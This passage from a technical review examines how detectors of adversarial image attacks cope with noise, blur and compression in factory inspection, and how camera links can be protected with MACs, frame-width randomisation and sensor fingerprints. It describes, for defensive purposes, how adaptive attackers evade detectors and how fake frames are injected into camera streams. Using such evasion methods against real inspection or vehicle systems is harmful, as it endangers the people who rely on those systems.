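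| Faces with altered expressions | 0.89 | 0.72 |

JPEG compression and the median filter both remove fine detail, so if compression has already removed much of the perturbation's finest pattern, the filter has less left to change. The AUROC for face swaps was 0.85 at JPEG quality 95 but 0.47, no better than guessing, at quality 70. Strong compression may also stop some attacks from working, so missing those would matter less, but these figures don't separate working attacks from failed ones.

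In an earlier pilot on the SigLIP+DINOv2 model, the filter distinguished clean images from attacks aimed at a different model with an AUROC of 0.872. The AUROC fell to 0.225 when the attacks were compared with real images compressed at quality 80, so filtering usually changed the model's output more for harmless compressed images than for attacked ones.

The problem can sometimes be solved. On another model, Kim and colleagues combined the responses to three filters and separated attacks from compressed images with an AUROC of 0.998. Smoothing and reducing the number of brightness levels affect perturbations and JPEG errors differently, so the combination contains information that a single filter loses. But this was another small pilot, and the combination would need refitting for every model and every site. The 0.998 is also somewhat suspect, given the failure of the perfect score at five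 depths.

These experiments used faces and gradient-based attacks, and their main subject was compression. They don't establish how often a detector would flag a noisy or blurred picture of a machined part. A production line that sends raw frames straight to the inspection model would also avoid the JPEG problem, although it could still arise when someone examines archived images that were saved as JPEGs.

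### Shaver parts without degraded controls

The best-known factory example is *Machine Beats Machine* (Rožanec, Papamartzivanos and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to filter out manipulated images before they reached the inspection model. It used 1,194 images of a decorative shaver part from a Philips factory in the Netherlands. Some were untouched, and the others had been altered by a PGD attack.

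Their best method compared each image with a plain white one, using the structural similarity index (SSIM). A clustering algorithm then sorted the images, without labels, into two groups that matched the untouched and attacked images, with at most one image in the wrong group.

SSIM normally compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images in small windows. A white image has no contrast or structure, so the formula reduces to

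SSIM = (510μ + c₁) / (μ² + 255² + c₁) × c₂ / (σ² + c₂)

where μ is the average brightness in the window, σ² is the variance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. This is another measure of pixel statistics. Anything that makes a surface darker or rougher lowers it, whether or not somebody did it on purpose.

With the usual value of 58.5 for c₂, the second factor can be worked out for a smooth surface photographed by the example camera:

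| Condition | Variance | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| Normal exposure | 3.4 | 0.95 |
| Two-step attack | 7.4 | 0.89 |
| Quarter exposure, fourfold gain | 14 | 0.81 |
| Eight-step attack | 67 | 0.46 |

A strong attack is easy to detect, but changing the camera settings lowers the factor more than the weak attack does. Any threshold that catches the weak attack would also flag every frame taken at the short exposure.

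The dataset used by Rožanec and colleagues contained no noisy, blurred or damaged control images, and the attacks were visible to the naked eye. The result shows that SSIM can separate strongly altered images of this part from untouched ones, but not that the method detects manipulation as such, because a roughness detector would have scored the same. They acknowledge that the method might miss weaker attacks and planned to test attacks that people can't see.

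They also found that two classifiers trained with labels did little better than guessing, while a simple clustering method separated the same images perfectly without labels. This is hard to explain, because images that differ so obviously should be easy for a classifier trained with labels to separate. There may have been a mistake in the training or scoring, and the near-perfect results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

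### What later studies added

A follow-up, *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (2023), extended the work to Iber-Oleff, a Portuguese maker of plastic components. It compared several attacks with several defences and found that training the inspection model on attacked images worked best. The comparison covers the inspection model's accuracy under attack, so it doesn't show how a manipulation detector would treat a blurred image of a part.

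Tests of detectors on images that are degraded but not attacked still appear to be rare in industrial work, and robotics research has the same gap. In *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026) compared only clean and attacked images. The validation accuracies they report for the first ten rounds of training are all 0.3, 0.7 or 1.0, which is what a validation set of three images would produce.

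Tests of detectors on degraded images are more common in general image research, though they often cover only noise. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) presents a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. The paper tests the detector by setting thresholds on clean images and then adding random noise to unattacked images. The table gives the resulting false-alarm rates.

| Size of the noise | Threshold set for 1% | Set for 5% | Set for 10% |
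|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.93% | 4.77% | 9.27% |
| 8/255 | 1.05% | 4.46% | 8.04% |
| 32/255 | 12.38% | 17.51% | 22.16% |

Noise up to 8/255 did no harm, which is encouraging for a well-lit camera. At 32/255, false alarms rose about twelvefold at the strictest threshold, the largest relative increase. A factory that wants very few false alarms would choose a strict threshold, so it is most at risk from untested degradation. The test also left out every image whose verdict changed because of the noise, although those are the images someone on a production line would most want to explain.

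*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) used CIFAR-C, a public set of small photographs with many kinds of artificial degradation, including motion blur and JPEG compression. It reports an accuracy of 96.4% and an AUROC of 0.99 under Gaussian noise, and cites this as evidence that the detector doesn't mistake natural degradation for an attack. Results for noise alone can't support such a broad claim, because in the face experiments strong noise looked much less like an attack than compression did.

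*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) has a better design, but it covers only adversarial patches, which are visible printed patterns. It trains detectors on images without noise, then adds noise to both the patched and the unpatched test images, so a detector can't score well by treating noise as a sign of an attack.

A factory could apply the same principle to its own parts with four groups of images: clean, degraded, manipulated, and both degraded and manipulated. It should set the threshold once, on the clean images, and report false alarms separately for each kind and strength of degradation. Where practical, real degradation is better than simulated degradation, because a simulation may miss side effects such as smoothing inside the camera. An engineer can produce real degradation by shortening the exposure, loosening the camera mount or unplugging a cable.

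If a detector flags none of n degraded images, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 images with no false alarms for each kind and strength of degradation. Consecutive frames from one shaking camera provide less evidence than the same number of independent images, because their blur is similar.

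All four groups also need the same file history. If the attacked images are fresh PNG files and the clean ones come from a compressed archive, a detector can score perfectly by recognising compression.

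## Detectors designed to separate noise from attack

A detector tuned only on clean and attacked images does not learn to tell noise from an attack, and several research groups have tried to build detectors that do. None of the detectors in this section were tested on production-line images. Most of the evidence comes from small everyday photographs, faces and WiFi signals.

### Harmless noise and a 30% false-alarm rate

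Yousefi and Debroy (2026), in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, studied a system in which a small device runs the first layers of an image classifier and sends the resulting features, instead of the image, to a server that runs the remaining layers. In their main example, the device sends 14 × 14 × 512 values, or about 100,000. An attacker on the link can replace the features with altered ones that make the server misclassify the image, and interference can also change them.

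Interference was simulated as large, isolated spikes in images from CIFAR-100, a public set of 60,000 photographs, each 32 × 32 pixels. Without noise, the baseline detector caught 94.5% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. With noise, it caught 95.8%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 30.1%.

A separate test measured how much the same kind of noise harmed the classifier itself:

| Noise level | Samples with noise | Values hit in a noisy sample | Change in classifier accuracy |
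|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 15% | 0.5% | 0.00 points |
| Moderate | 30% | 1% | −0.16 points |
| Severe | 30% | 10% | −0.57 points |
| Extreme | 50% | 15% | −8.29 points |

The spikes also get larger from one level to the next. If the averages cover all samples, severe noise lowered the score on the noisy samples by only about 1.9 points. On a production line with a detector like this, the inspection model could be working normally while the detector flagged almost a third of the good images as attacks.

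### Why one spike upsets the score

The baseline detector uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses the features to a short code of 128 numbers and then reconstructs them. It trains only on features from an initial period that the operator assumes to be free of attacks. The detector calculates two scores. The reconstruction error is

RE = ‖h − h_r‖²

where h is the list of received features and h_r is the reconstruction, so RE is the sum of the squared differences. The latent shift is the distance between the code and the one the network expects for normal features. Attacked features tend to score high on both, but so do features with a few large spikes, because squaring gives a spike enormous weight.

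The remedy adds two measures that spikes barely affect. For each feature, the residual is the absolute difference between the received and reconstructed values. The detector takes the median of the residuals and their median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the residuals from their own median. An invented example with five residuals shows the difference:

| Residuals | Mean | Median | MAD | Sum of squares |
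|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 55 |
| One spike: 1, 2, 3, 4, 100 | 22 | 3 | 1 | 10,030 |
| All doubled: 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 220 |

The spike moves the mean from 3 to 22 because every value counts towards the mean in proportion to its size. The median depends only on the middle value, so it stays at 3. The spike looks far more suspicious than the change that affects every value when judged by the sum of squares, but less suspicious when judged by the median and the MAD.

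A one-class support vector machine combines the four numbers. It learns a boundary around normal examples and flags anything outside it, so it needs no examples of attacks. The whole check took about 13 milliseconds per sample, fast enough for a line that takes ten images a second.

### How well the remedy works

The table gives the AUROC of the new detector, with the baseline in brackets. Attack strength runs from 0 to 1 and sets how far the attacker moves the features.

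| Attack strength | Moderate noise | Severe noise | Extreme noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.824 (0.348) | 0.820 (0.548) | 0.601 (0.566) |
| 0.4 | 0.819 (0.370) | 0.744 (0.567) | 0.685 (0.639) |
| 0.6 | 0.834 (0.685) | 0.853 (0.603) | 0.689 (0.641) |
| 0.8 | 0.815 (0.443) | 0.555 (0.314) | 0.465 (0.434) |
| 1.0 | 0.857 (0.730) | 0.657 (0.647) | 0.594 (0.510) |
| Average | 0.83 (0.52) | 0.73 (0.54) | 0.61 (0.56) |

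The new measures help a great deal under moderate noise. Under extreme noise, the detector is not much better than guessing, and at strength 0.8 it is slightly worse than guessing. The MAD should in principle withstand spikes in up to half the values, and even extreme noise affects only 15% of them. The detector probably fails because every feature influences the whole code, so a spike in one feature also spoils the reconstruction of the others.

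Performance also depends on where the designer splits the network. With severe noise and an attack strength of 0.8, AUROC was at least 0.99 at three earlier layers but 0.555 at the layer in the table. Yousefi and Debroy explain that attacks on earlier layers are less convincing and easier to detect. On another network, MobileNet, the detector scored above 0.9 at two layers under extreme noise.

Some of these figures are erratic. Under severe noise, AUROC drops from 0.853 to 0.555 as the attack gets stronger, although a stronger attack should be easier to detect. The baseline is also inconsistent. It classified 83.5% of samples correctly in the first noisy test but only 46% to 51% in four of the five tests with moderate noise, where the new detector got 84% to 88% right. Part of the new detector's improvement may therefore come from the baseline's unusually poor results.

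The remedy works for spikes because its designers knew to expect them. It might also work for flipped bits and hot pixels, which are similar, but ordinary sensor noise affects every pixel. Switching the example camera to its short-exposure, high-gain setting doubles the noise everywhere, which looks like the last row of the small example, the row that resembles an attack. A factory would have to train the detector on normal images taken at both settings.

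### Training with a third label

A more direct approach is to give the detector examples of noise with their own label. Jain, Roy and colleagues (2024) did this in *Discerning the Chaos*, using photographs of faces. The attacked model predicted whether each face was male or female.

They prepared five versions of every training image: the original, two attacked copies and two noisy copies. Because all five show the same face, the detector can't separate the groups by what is in the picture. It turns each image into 128 numbers, and training pulls each group towards its own centre and pushes it away from the centres of other groups. The quantity that training minimises has the form

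0.3 × (distance to own centre) − 0.7 × (distance to other centres)

so pushing the groups apart counts for more than making each one compact. One part of the training separates originals from altered images, a second separates attacks from noise, and a third separates the two attacks from each other and the two kinds of noise from each other. The researchers then froze this network and trained three more layers to label each image as original, attacked or noisy.

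The table shows the results on 19,962 test images from CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs.

| Test images | Seen in training | Face model correct | Detector correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 99.58% | 99.52% |
| One-step gradient attack | Yes | 4.90% | 99.98% |
| PGD attack | Yes | 0.42% | 99.5% |
| Gaussian noise | Yes | 97.80% | 91.33% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Yes | 98.12% | 99.63% |
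| Three other attacks | No | 0.02–5.67% | 99.92–99.95% |
| Speckle noise | No | 97.80% | 94.30% |

Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white, and speckle noise grows with brightness. The detector labelled almost every attack correctly and also handled a kind of noise it wasn't trained on. It did worst on Gaussian noise, mislabelling 8.7% of the images. The published score doesn't separate images mislabelled as original from those mislabelled as attacked. Mistaking faint noise for a clean image does no harm, but mistaking it for an attack is a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate on Gaussian-noise images could be anywhere from 0% to 8.7%.

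The unseen examples were similar to the training examples, since all three new attacks are closely related to the one-step attack and PGD, and speckle is closely related to Gaussian noise. On a smaller set of faces, the detector recognised only 84.2% of images from an unseen attack of a different type, and it mislabelled 8% of the originals.

Three labels are still clearly better than two, because the detector can label a noisy image as something other than "attacked". But it must choose one of the three even when an image has a kind of fault that was not in the training data. Jain and colleagues trained on noise, so their detector had no examples showing how to label a frame with missing rows or a smeared edge. A factory could add training examples of each fault it knows about.

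### Testing whether the disturbance is fragile

Another approach is to test whether the arrangement of a disturbance matters. An adversarial perturbation works because it shifts each pixel's value in the direction that helps the attacker, so randomly rearranging the same changes should destroy its effect. Rearranging random noise should make little difference because its arrangement is already random.

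Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, in *Noise, Why Can’t You Bend?*, used this idea in 2026 to build NoiFi, a detector for systems that recognise human or robot movements from disturbances in WiFi signals. It works in four steps:

1. An autoencoder trained on clean signals reconstructs the input without noise.
2. The detector subtracts the reconstruction from the input, which leaves an estimate of the disturbance.
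3. It makes five copies of the disturbance and shuffles the values in each one.
4. It feeds the disturbance and the shuffled copies through most of the target classifier and measures the average distance between their features.

A large distance means the arrangement mattered. In the linear model with 10,000 weights, shuffling a two-step attack typically reduces the score shift from 20,000 to about 200, the same shift that random noise of that size causes.

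Tan and colleagues tried a similar approach on photographs in 2023. They estimated the noise in an image, generated at least 50 versions with random noise of the same mean and spread, and compared the network's internal responses. They found the resulting thresholds unreliable and switched to a different method.

NoiSec is an older detector that learns in advance what Gaussian noise looks like. NoiFi did much better than NoiSec, even when the harmless noise was not Gaussian. The table gives AUROC for separating one type of attack from four kinds of harmless noise.

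| Harmless noise | NoiFi | NoiSec |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled attack | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Impulses in about 1% of values | 0.986 | 0.936 |
| Bursts in small patches | 0.979 | 0.904 |

The first row is the paper's default test, which is easy because NoiFi flags disturbances whose effect changes when they are shuffled, and the harmless examples in this test are attacks that have already been shuffled. The last two rows are more informative. NoiFi also performed poorly against some attacks. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate below 1%, it detected only 45% of one-step gradient attacks on one dataset, although its AUROC was 0.960. A detector with a high AUROC can therefore still miss many attacks at the strict thresholds a factory would want.

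Shahriar and colleagues also tested small chest X-rays, where AUROC was at least 0.903. X-rays are closer to industrial inspection, but several common image faults have a spatial arrangement. A lost packet leaves a solid black bar, and shuffling would scatter it into thousands of dark dots, which most networks would process very differently. NoiFi might therefore flag the bar as an attack. A crack could cause the same problem if the autoencoder had learned only from good parts, because it would reconstruct the part without the crack and treat the crack as the disturbance. These are predictions that an engineer could check in an afternoon.

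### Comparing an image with a rounded copy

*Provable Adversarial Detection* compares two representations of an image, the usual list of features from a neural network and the image after an unusual kind of rounding called prime quantisation.

The method multiplies each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a power of ten and drops the decimals. It then moves the result to the prime number just below or just above it, depending on a secret bit for that pixel. With a multiplier of 100, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the output is 0.37 or 0.41. A value of 0.385 also becomes 38 and gives the same output. The gaps between primes are irregular, and the secret bits make the rounding hard for an attacker to predict.

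The detector then finds the closest reference images in each representation. A successful attack moves the image's features towards the wrong class, while the rounded pixels stay near their original position. The detector measures this mismatch with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the spacing of points within one group with the spacing within the other, so the two groups don't need a common coordinate system. A trained classifier uses six such measurements to classify the image.

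In the paper's own comparison, detection accuracy was 94% with prime numbers and 61% to 62% with three other rounding schemes, including ordinary even steps. Prime numbers seem an odd choice, and the paper offers little explanation for such a large gap, so the result needs replication.

Rounding to primes does not remove ordinary noise. With a multiplier of 10,000, it can remove changes of at most about 0.0018, while one step of an 8-bit image is 0.0039. Even the mildest sensor noise therefore changes the rounded image, so any tolerance to noise must come from comparing neighbours.

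The paper tabulates results for only one natural degradation, Gaussian noise. It classes Gaussian blur as an attack and counts the 73% of blurred images that the detector flagged as correct detections. The same behaviour would cause repeated false alarms if a camera on a production line drifted out of focus.

The mathematical guarantee doesn't show that the detector can tell noise from attack either. The paper defines an adversarial perturbation as any change to the pixels, with an optional limit on its size. This definition applies regardless of who made the change, why, or whether it altered the verdict, so it also covers sensor noise within the limit.

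### What the training labels teach

Researchers disagree about which disturbances count as attacks, which affects what their detectors learn. In *Detecting Adversarial Data via Perturbation Forgery*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted a detector that would recognise attacks it had never seen. They measured the average and covariance of the changes made by a simple attack, varied these statistics slightly, and drew random noise from the result. They added this noise, which they had not designed to fool any model, to selected areas of clean images and labelled the images as adversarial.

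NoiFi's default test does nearly the opposite. It shuffles the changes made by an attack and labels the result as harmless noise, whereas Wang and colleagues label random noise with the statistics of an attack as an attack. The two disturbances are not identical, because shuffling destroys the relationships between neighbouring values and Wang and colleagues' method keeps some of them.

Both choices can be sensible. If real attacks leave a particular texture, a detector that recognises the texture will catch them, even if some of its training examples could not fool a model. But such a detector has learned to recognise a kind of disturbance, so it will also flag images from a camera that produces the same texture.

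NoiFi comes closer to detecting purpose, because it tests whether the disturbance suits the model it might be meant to fool. But it defines benign noise as noise that doesn't affect the prediction. That definition excludes ordinary faults that cause a wrong verdict, which are the cases someone has to investigate on a production line.

### When the attacker knows about the detector

All these detectors rely on some property that attacks usually have, and an adaptive attacker can try to design an attack without it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors and defeated all of them with attacks that took the detector into account. They concluded that several properties researchers had thought essential to adversarial examples were not.

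*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a more general reason for doubt. Suppose a detector never flags a clean image, and suppose that whenever someone changes a clean image by up to ε, either the detector flags the result or the model still classifies it correctly. If an attacker changes a clean image by up to ε/2, a search of every image within ε/2 of the result must find one that the detector doesn't flag, because the clean original is within that distance. Any unflagged image the search finds is at most ε from the original, so the model classifies it correctly.

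The search would take far too long to run, but it proves that a perfect detector at ε implies a perfect classifier at ε/2. The same argument applies to imperfect detectors, with matching error rates. Tramèr used this argument to check published detectors and found that most of their claims implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed.

The result can be used to check claims about detectors in inspection. If a supplier claims that a manipulation detector catches nearly every attack at a budget of 4/255, even from an attacker who knows all about it, the claim implies that a nearly perfect inspection model is possible at 2/255. That would be a major advance, since COBRA, one of the hardened anomaly detectors, had an average AUROC of 0.751 under attack at 2/255. A buyer should therefore ask for very strong evidence. The argument doesn't apply to attackers who don't know about the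 detector, so a detector can still be worth having against them.

The best argument for these detectors is that evading them may weaken the attack. In the linear model, suppose a detector could measure exactly how far a disturbance shifts the score and flagged any shift above 600, three times the typical effect of noise. It would raise a false alarm on about one noisy image in 370. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection would be limited to a shift of 600 instead of 20,000, and could change the verdict only on parts already close to the threshold.

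Real detectors only approximate this. Still, Shahriar and colleagues tested attackers who also tried to keep NoiFi's score low. The more weight the attackers gave to staying hidden, the less often their attacks succeeded, and NoiFi recognised nearly all of the attacks. The test didn't cover every part of the detector, so a stronger attack may exist. *Provable Adversarial Detection* reports that its detector's accuracy fell from about 97% to between 84% and 90% against attackers who knew everything except the secret bits. An intruder who can read files on the inspection computer might know those bits too.

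An attack can sometimes evade a detector and still keep much of its effect. In *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, Chen, Ji and Guo (2026) found that an attack on a simulated robot-planning task could keep 56% of its effect while looking less suspicious than clean input in most comparisons. They still conclude that the defence holds, because attacks that evaded it more completely lost most of their effect. In inspection, however, 56% of the effect could be enough to change the verdict on a part near the threshold. Detectors make attacks harder and often weaker, but none of these results would justify treating an unflagged image as safe.

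Yousefi and Debroy assumed an attacker who couldn't see the detector or query it, so their results say nothing about this problem.

### From a kind of disturbance to an intention

A detector that uses only pixels must give identical images the same score, whatever caused them. If a lost packet and a deliberately blocked packet would leave the same black bar in an image, no such detector can tell which occurred.

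In other cases the pixels are strong evidence of how a disturbance arose. In the linear model, the effect of independent noise on the score would have to be 100 standard deviations from its average to match the attack's, which will never happen by chance. A disturbance that well aligned with a particular inspection model was almost certainly optimised against that model or a similar one.

A detector can correctly identify images as adversarially optimised when the plant is not under attack. A factory that hardens its model by training on such images will have them on file, and a mistake in a file path could send some to the live system. A security team might also be running an authorised test.

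The opposite mistake, taking a "degraded" label to rule out sabotage, is probably more common. Someone who wants to disrupt a line can loosen a camera, damage a cable or turn down a lamp. The images would then have real blur, missing data and sensor noise, and a perfect three-way detector would label them as degraded, since the label describes only the image.

A detector would be more useful if it reported what it found, such as "isolated spikes", "missing rows" or "change aligned with the inspection model", and left investigators to decide whether it was an attack. A technician who reads "missing rows" knows to check the packet counters. An alert for "change aligned with the inspection model" should go to the security team, who can find out whether anyone was running a test.

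## Evidence from outside the image

The easiest way to check a suspicious image is usually to photograph the part again, although this takes some production time. The second image helps show whether the problem is in the part, the camera, the machine or the data transfer. The predictions in the table are based on how each fault arises, not on an experiment.

| Cause | Second exposure, same camera | Second camera | Next part |
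|---|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | New random pattern | Its own random pattern | New random pattern |
| Hot pixel | Same pixel | Absent | Same pixel |
| Lost packet | Usually absent | Absent, unless both cameras share an overloaded network | Usually absent |
| Vibration | Recurs while the machine runs, but varies | Recurs if the part or a shared mount is shaking | Recurs |
| Crack, dirt or sticker on the part | Stays on the part | Visible, if the angle and light allow | Absent |
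| Compromised link or computer | Whatever the attacker chooses | Normal, unless the attacker controls that link too | Whatever the attacker chooses |

On a moving belt, the second exposure also distinguishes marks on the part from sensor faults. The example belt moves at 0.5 m/s, so the part travels 5 millimetres, or 100 pixels, in ten milliseconds. A crack moves with the part, while a hot pixel stays at the same place in the image.

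If one packet in 10,000 goes missing at random, the chance that a second image of the same part lacks the same packet is also one in 10,000. When packets are lost in bursts, a full packet queue can damage both images, so it is better to wait a moment before retaking. If the verdict changes between two exposures that look clean, the part's score is probably near the threshold. Averaging four exposures halves the random noise and may be enough to give a clear verdict.

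The part itself is the best evidence, because nobody can alter it over the network. If a technician finds an obvious crack where the image shows a smooth surface, sensor noise can't explain the difference, but an old frame, a frame of the wrong part or a deliberate alteration could. A technician can also tell a sticker from a crack far more easily than most inspection models.

A clean second image is weaker evidence about the link, because an attacker who controls the link can alter both images, so that the alteration looks like a mark on the part, or only the first, so that it looks like a temporary fault.

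### Checksums and message authentication codes

To check the link for tampering, the receiver needs a value that an attacker can't calculate. An ordinary checksum doesn't qualify, because anyone who changes the data can recalculate it.

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short number calculated from the data and a secret key shared by the camera and the receiver. The camera sends the code with each frame, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. Someone without the key can change the pixels but can only guess the new code. A guess at a 128-bit code succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts.

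The code should cover the frame number as well as the pixels. Otherwise an attacker can record a frame of a good part with its valid code and resend both when a cracked part passes. Sledevič and Andriukaitis caution that authenticated encryption, which combines secrecy with such a check, may not by itself distinguish a legitimate resend from a malicious replay.

One camera system has a separate check for replayed frames, which raises an alarm if a frame's number is no higher than the previous frame's or if the frame arrives at the wrong time. In a test of 100,000 frames, it caught every replay and raised false alarms on 0.2% of harmless events, but the replayed frames kept their old numbers. If an attacker renumbered the frames and sent them on time, they would pass the check unless a message authentication code (MAC) protected the numbers.

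The tampering test has a similar weakness. The researchers flipped random bits, and a CRC caught 99.98% of the altered frames. Random flips resemble cable damage more than an attack, since an attacker would recalculate the CRC to match the altered frame. A 32-bit CRC should miss far fewer random errors than two in 10,000, so the misses probably had some other cause.

The optional encryption core in Sledevič and Andriukaitis's camera could provide the missing protection. It uses 0.4% of the programmable chip's logic, and all the security functions together use 1.6% without slowing the camera. Doing the same work in software can be too slow. They list another system whose processor takes about 37 milliseconds to encrypt each large image, while their camera delivers a frame every 10 milliseconds.

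### When the two checks disagree

Suppose the camera calculates a checksum and a message authentication code (MAC) over each whole frame, and the software keeps frames that fail. Ethernet's CRC wouldn't work as the checksum, because the network card discards a damaged packet before the software can check its MAC.

| Checksum | MAC | Most likely explanation | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
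| Passes | Passes | The data is unchanged since the camera signed it | A change before signing, or a stolen key |
| Fails | Passes | The pixels are intact and the checksum itself is damaged | A software error in the checksum |
| Passes | Fails | Someone changed the data and recalculated the checksum, or the keys don't match | Damage before a device recalculated the checksum |
| Fails | Fails | Damage during transfer | An attacker who wants it to look like damage |

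A failed MAC check shows that the data or the MAC changed, or that the two ends are using different keys, but it doesn't show why. After a technician replaces a camera, every frame may fail until someone installs the right key, and an alert that treats each failure as an attack would raise thousands of false alarms an hour. A passing checksum rules out nearly all random damage on the cable, but a switch can still damage the data and then calculate a new checksum for it, as in the Twitter failure.

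An attacker can make an alteration look like an accident by leaving the old checksum in place, so that both the checksum and the MAC fail. If the line rejects every frame with a failed MAC, the attacker can force retakes and stoppages but can't get a cracked part accepted. That is possible only if the software uses damaged frames anyway, perhaps to keep the line moving. The decision to use a frame should therefore depend on the MAC alone. The checksum can help decide whether to send a technician first, but it can't rule out sabotage.

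An image that passes both checks may still have been manipulated, because a MAC protects only what the camera signs. It doesn't detect a sticker on the part, a dimmed lamp, or electromagnetic interference that changes the signal before digitisation, as in the CCD experiments. A chip hidden between the sensor and the camera's processor could also alter the pixels before signing, and the false image would then carry a valid MAC.

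### Fake frames in a test car

Many cameras already in factories can't calculate a MAC. Peri and Wool, of Tel Aviv University, looked for a defence that works with such cameras. They imagined an attacker who has broken into another computer on a car's network and wants to stop the car by adding a stop sign or a red light to the camera images. Their test car used an industrial camera, so many of their findings apply to inspection.

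They built three attacks:

- Full-frame injection orders the camera to stop, sends prepared frames in its place and then restarts it.
- Stripe injection leaves the camera running and sends false packets with the right frame number just ahead of the genuine ones. A recognisable stop sign needed 135 of the 1,216 rows, and a red light needed 65.
- Patch injection copies a stripe from the previous genuine frame, adds the sign and sends the result in the same way, so nearly everything else in the picture looks right.

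The first checks tried were passive, meaning they only monitored the traffic. Some looked for unexpected image sizes, frame numbers or timestamps. Others looked for frames identical to the one before, or for sudden changes in colour or in the position of distinctive points.

These checks caught a clumsy attacker who repeated one image of a stop sign and got the timestamps wrong. But the frame-number check missed the start of the attack, and an ordinary lost packet set off a false alarm. The researchers suggest accepting a small range of frame numbers to avoid such alarms.

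Careful attackers did much better because they can listen to the traffic and copy plausible numbers and timestamps, which leaves only the image checks to detect them. On 10,000 pairs of frames from the test car, the colour check detected full-frame stop signs without error. On 100,000 pairs from public driving videos, neither the colour check nor the position check detected patches better than chance.

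### Asking for a random width

Their other defence changes something the attacker has to predict. Before each frame, a control unit asks the camera for a randomly chosen width, and it checks that the frame arrives with that width. With b random bits per frame, there are 2ᵇ possible widths:

width = 1936 − 2k, where k is a whole number from 0 to 2ᵇ − 1

Three bits give eight widths from 1,936 down to 1,922 pixels, a loss of less than 1% of the picture. The camera sometimes responds one frame late, so the unit accepts either of the last two widths it asked for. A fake frame of fixed width should then fail with probability

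(1 − 1/2ᵇ)²

| Possible widths | Fake frames caught, predicted | Fake frames caught, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 17% |
| 4 | 56% | 43% |
| 8 | 77% | 73% |

This check distorts stripes and patches but doesn't detect them, because they don't change the stated width of the frame. Pixels travel in one sequence, row after row. If an attacker prepares a stripe for rows of 1,936 pixels and the frame has rows of 1,930, each row of the stripe starts six pixels further along than the one above. Over 135 rows, this slants the stop sign by 810 pixels. Its colours also change, because neighbouring pixels on the sensor sit behind filters of different colours.

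With eight widths, the best attack got four fake frames in a row past the check, with a probability of 0.19%. Peri and Wool report this as 0.2 seconds, the length of four frames at 20 frames a second, but their camera ran at five, so four frames lasted 0.8 seconds. Stopping a car takes at least 2.58 seconds, or 52 frames at the higher rate, so the defence has plenty of margin. For stripes and patches, the longest success lasted three frames, with probabilities of 0.19% and 0.85%.

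The result assumes that the attacker can't read the width requests and doesn't have time to capture the current frame, alter it and send it on. Peri and Wool acknowledge that an attacker who hears the requests could prepare one version for each width and defeat the defence. This seems a serious gap, since their own attack tool records traffic in both directions and sends commands to the camera. The first packet of each genuine frame also contains the width. The rest of the frame takes about 19 milliseconds to arrive over a gigabit link, which might be long enough for the attacker to choose a matching stripe.

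### What would change in a factory

A factory has a harder problem than the car, because an inspection verdict may depend on a single frame. With eight widths, 27% of the fake frames escaped detection, so an attacker who wanted one cracked part to pass would have better than a one in four chance. If each attempt is independent, the chance of passing ten cracked parts in ten attempts is about one in half a million.

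Because the factory triggers the camera itself, it can set the width before each trigger and accept only that width. This cuts the chance that a blind guess succeeds to one in eight. Using more widths would reduce the chance further but make the picture narrower.

The time limit on the attacker is less realistic in a factory. The vial line has 500 milliseconds between acquisitions, which gives an attacker plenty of time to receive a genuine frame, perturb it and send it on at the correct width. A strict deadline for each frame's arrival would make this harder. A random width detects fake frames prepared in advance, but not careful changes to a real one.

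Image checks designed for road scenes would also behave differently on industrial images, because good parts look alike and a replayed picture of one would not cause a sudden change. Sensor noise never repeats exactly, so two identical frames are very suspicious, but an attacker can avoid detection by adding a little random noise to the replay.

Peri and Wool also suggest varying the exposure time or gain, though a change in brightness is harder to verify than a change in width. Steady factory lighting should make verification easier. If the controller shortens the exposure by 10%, the whole image should get about 10% darker, and a frame recorded earlier at the normal exposure won't match.

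### Sensor fingerprints

Pixels differ slightly in sensitivity, and these fixed differences form a pattern particular to each sensor. An engineer can record the pattern by averaging many frames of a plain surface, which reduces the random noise and leaves the fixed pattern. Comparing an image with this pattern can show whether the image came from the right camera.

Suppose the sensitivities typically differ by 0.5%. At half brightness, this is 0.64 steps, well below the example camera's noise of 1.84 steps. But the comparison adds up evidence from every pixel. On a plain surface with N pixels, the match exceeds the typical random match by a factor of about

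√N × 0.64 / 1.84

This gives about 350 for a million pixels, 17 for a patch of 50 × 50 pixels and 3.5 for one of 10 × 10. A frame from a different camera or a large pasted area would be easy to recognise. A very small pasted area might go undetected, especially where texture hides the pattern.

The fingerprint does not help detect an ordinary adversarial perturbation. Changing pixel values by two steps leaves the original pattern in place, so the altered frame still matches the right camera. A replayed frame also matches. An attacker with enough recorded frames can estimate the fingerprint and add it to a forged image. The fingerprint is also weaker in images from cameras that correct the differences between pixels before sending.

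Manufacturing differences can also supply the secret key for a MAC. Sledevič and Andriukaitis cite a system that derives the key from the image sensor and checks the code in a protected part of the processor. This ties the key to one device, which is better than storing the same key in every camera.

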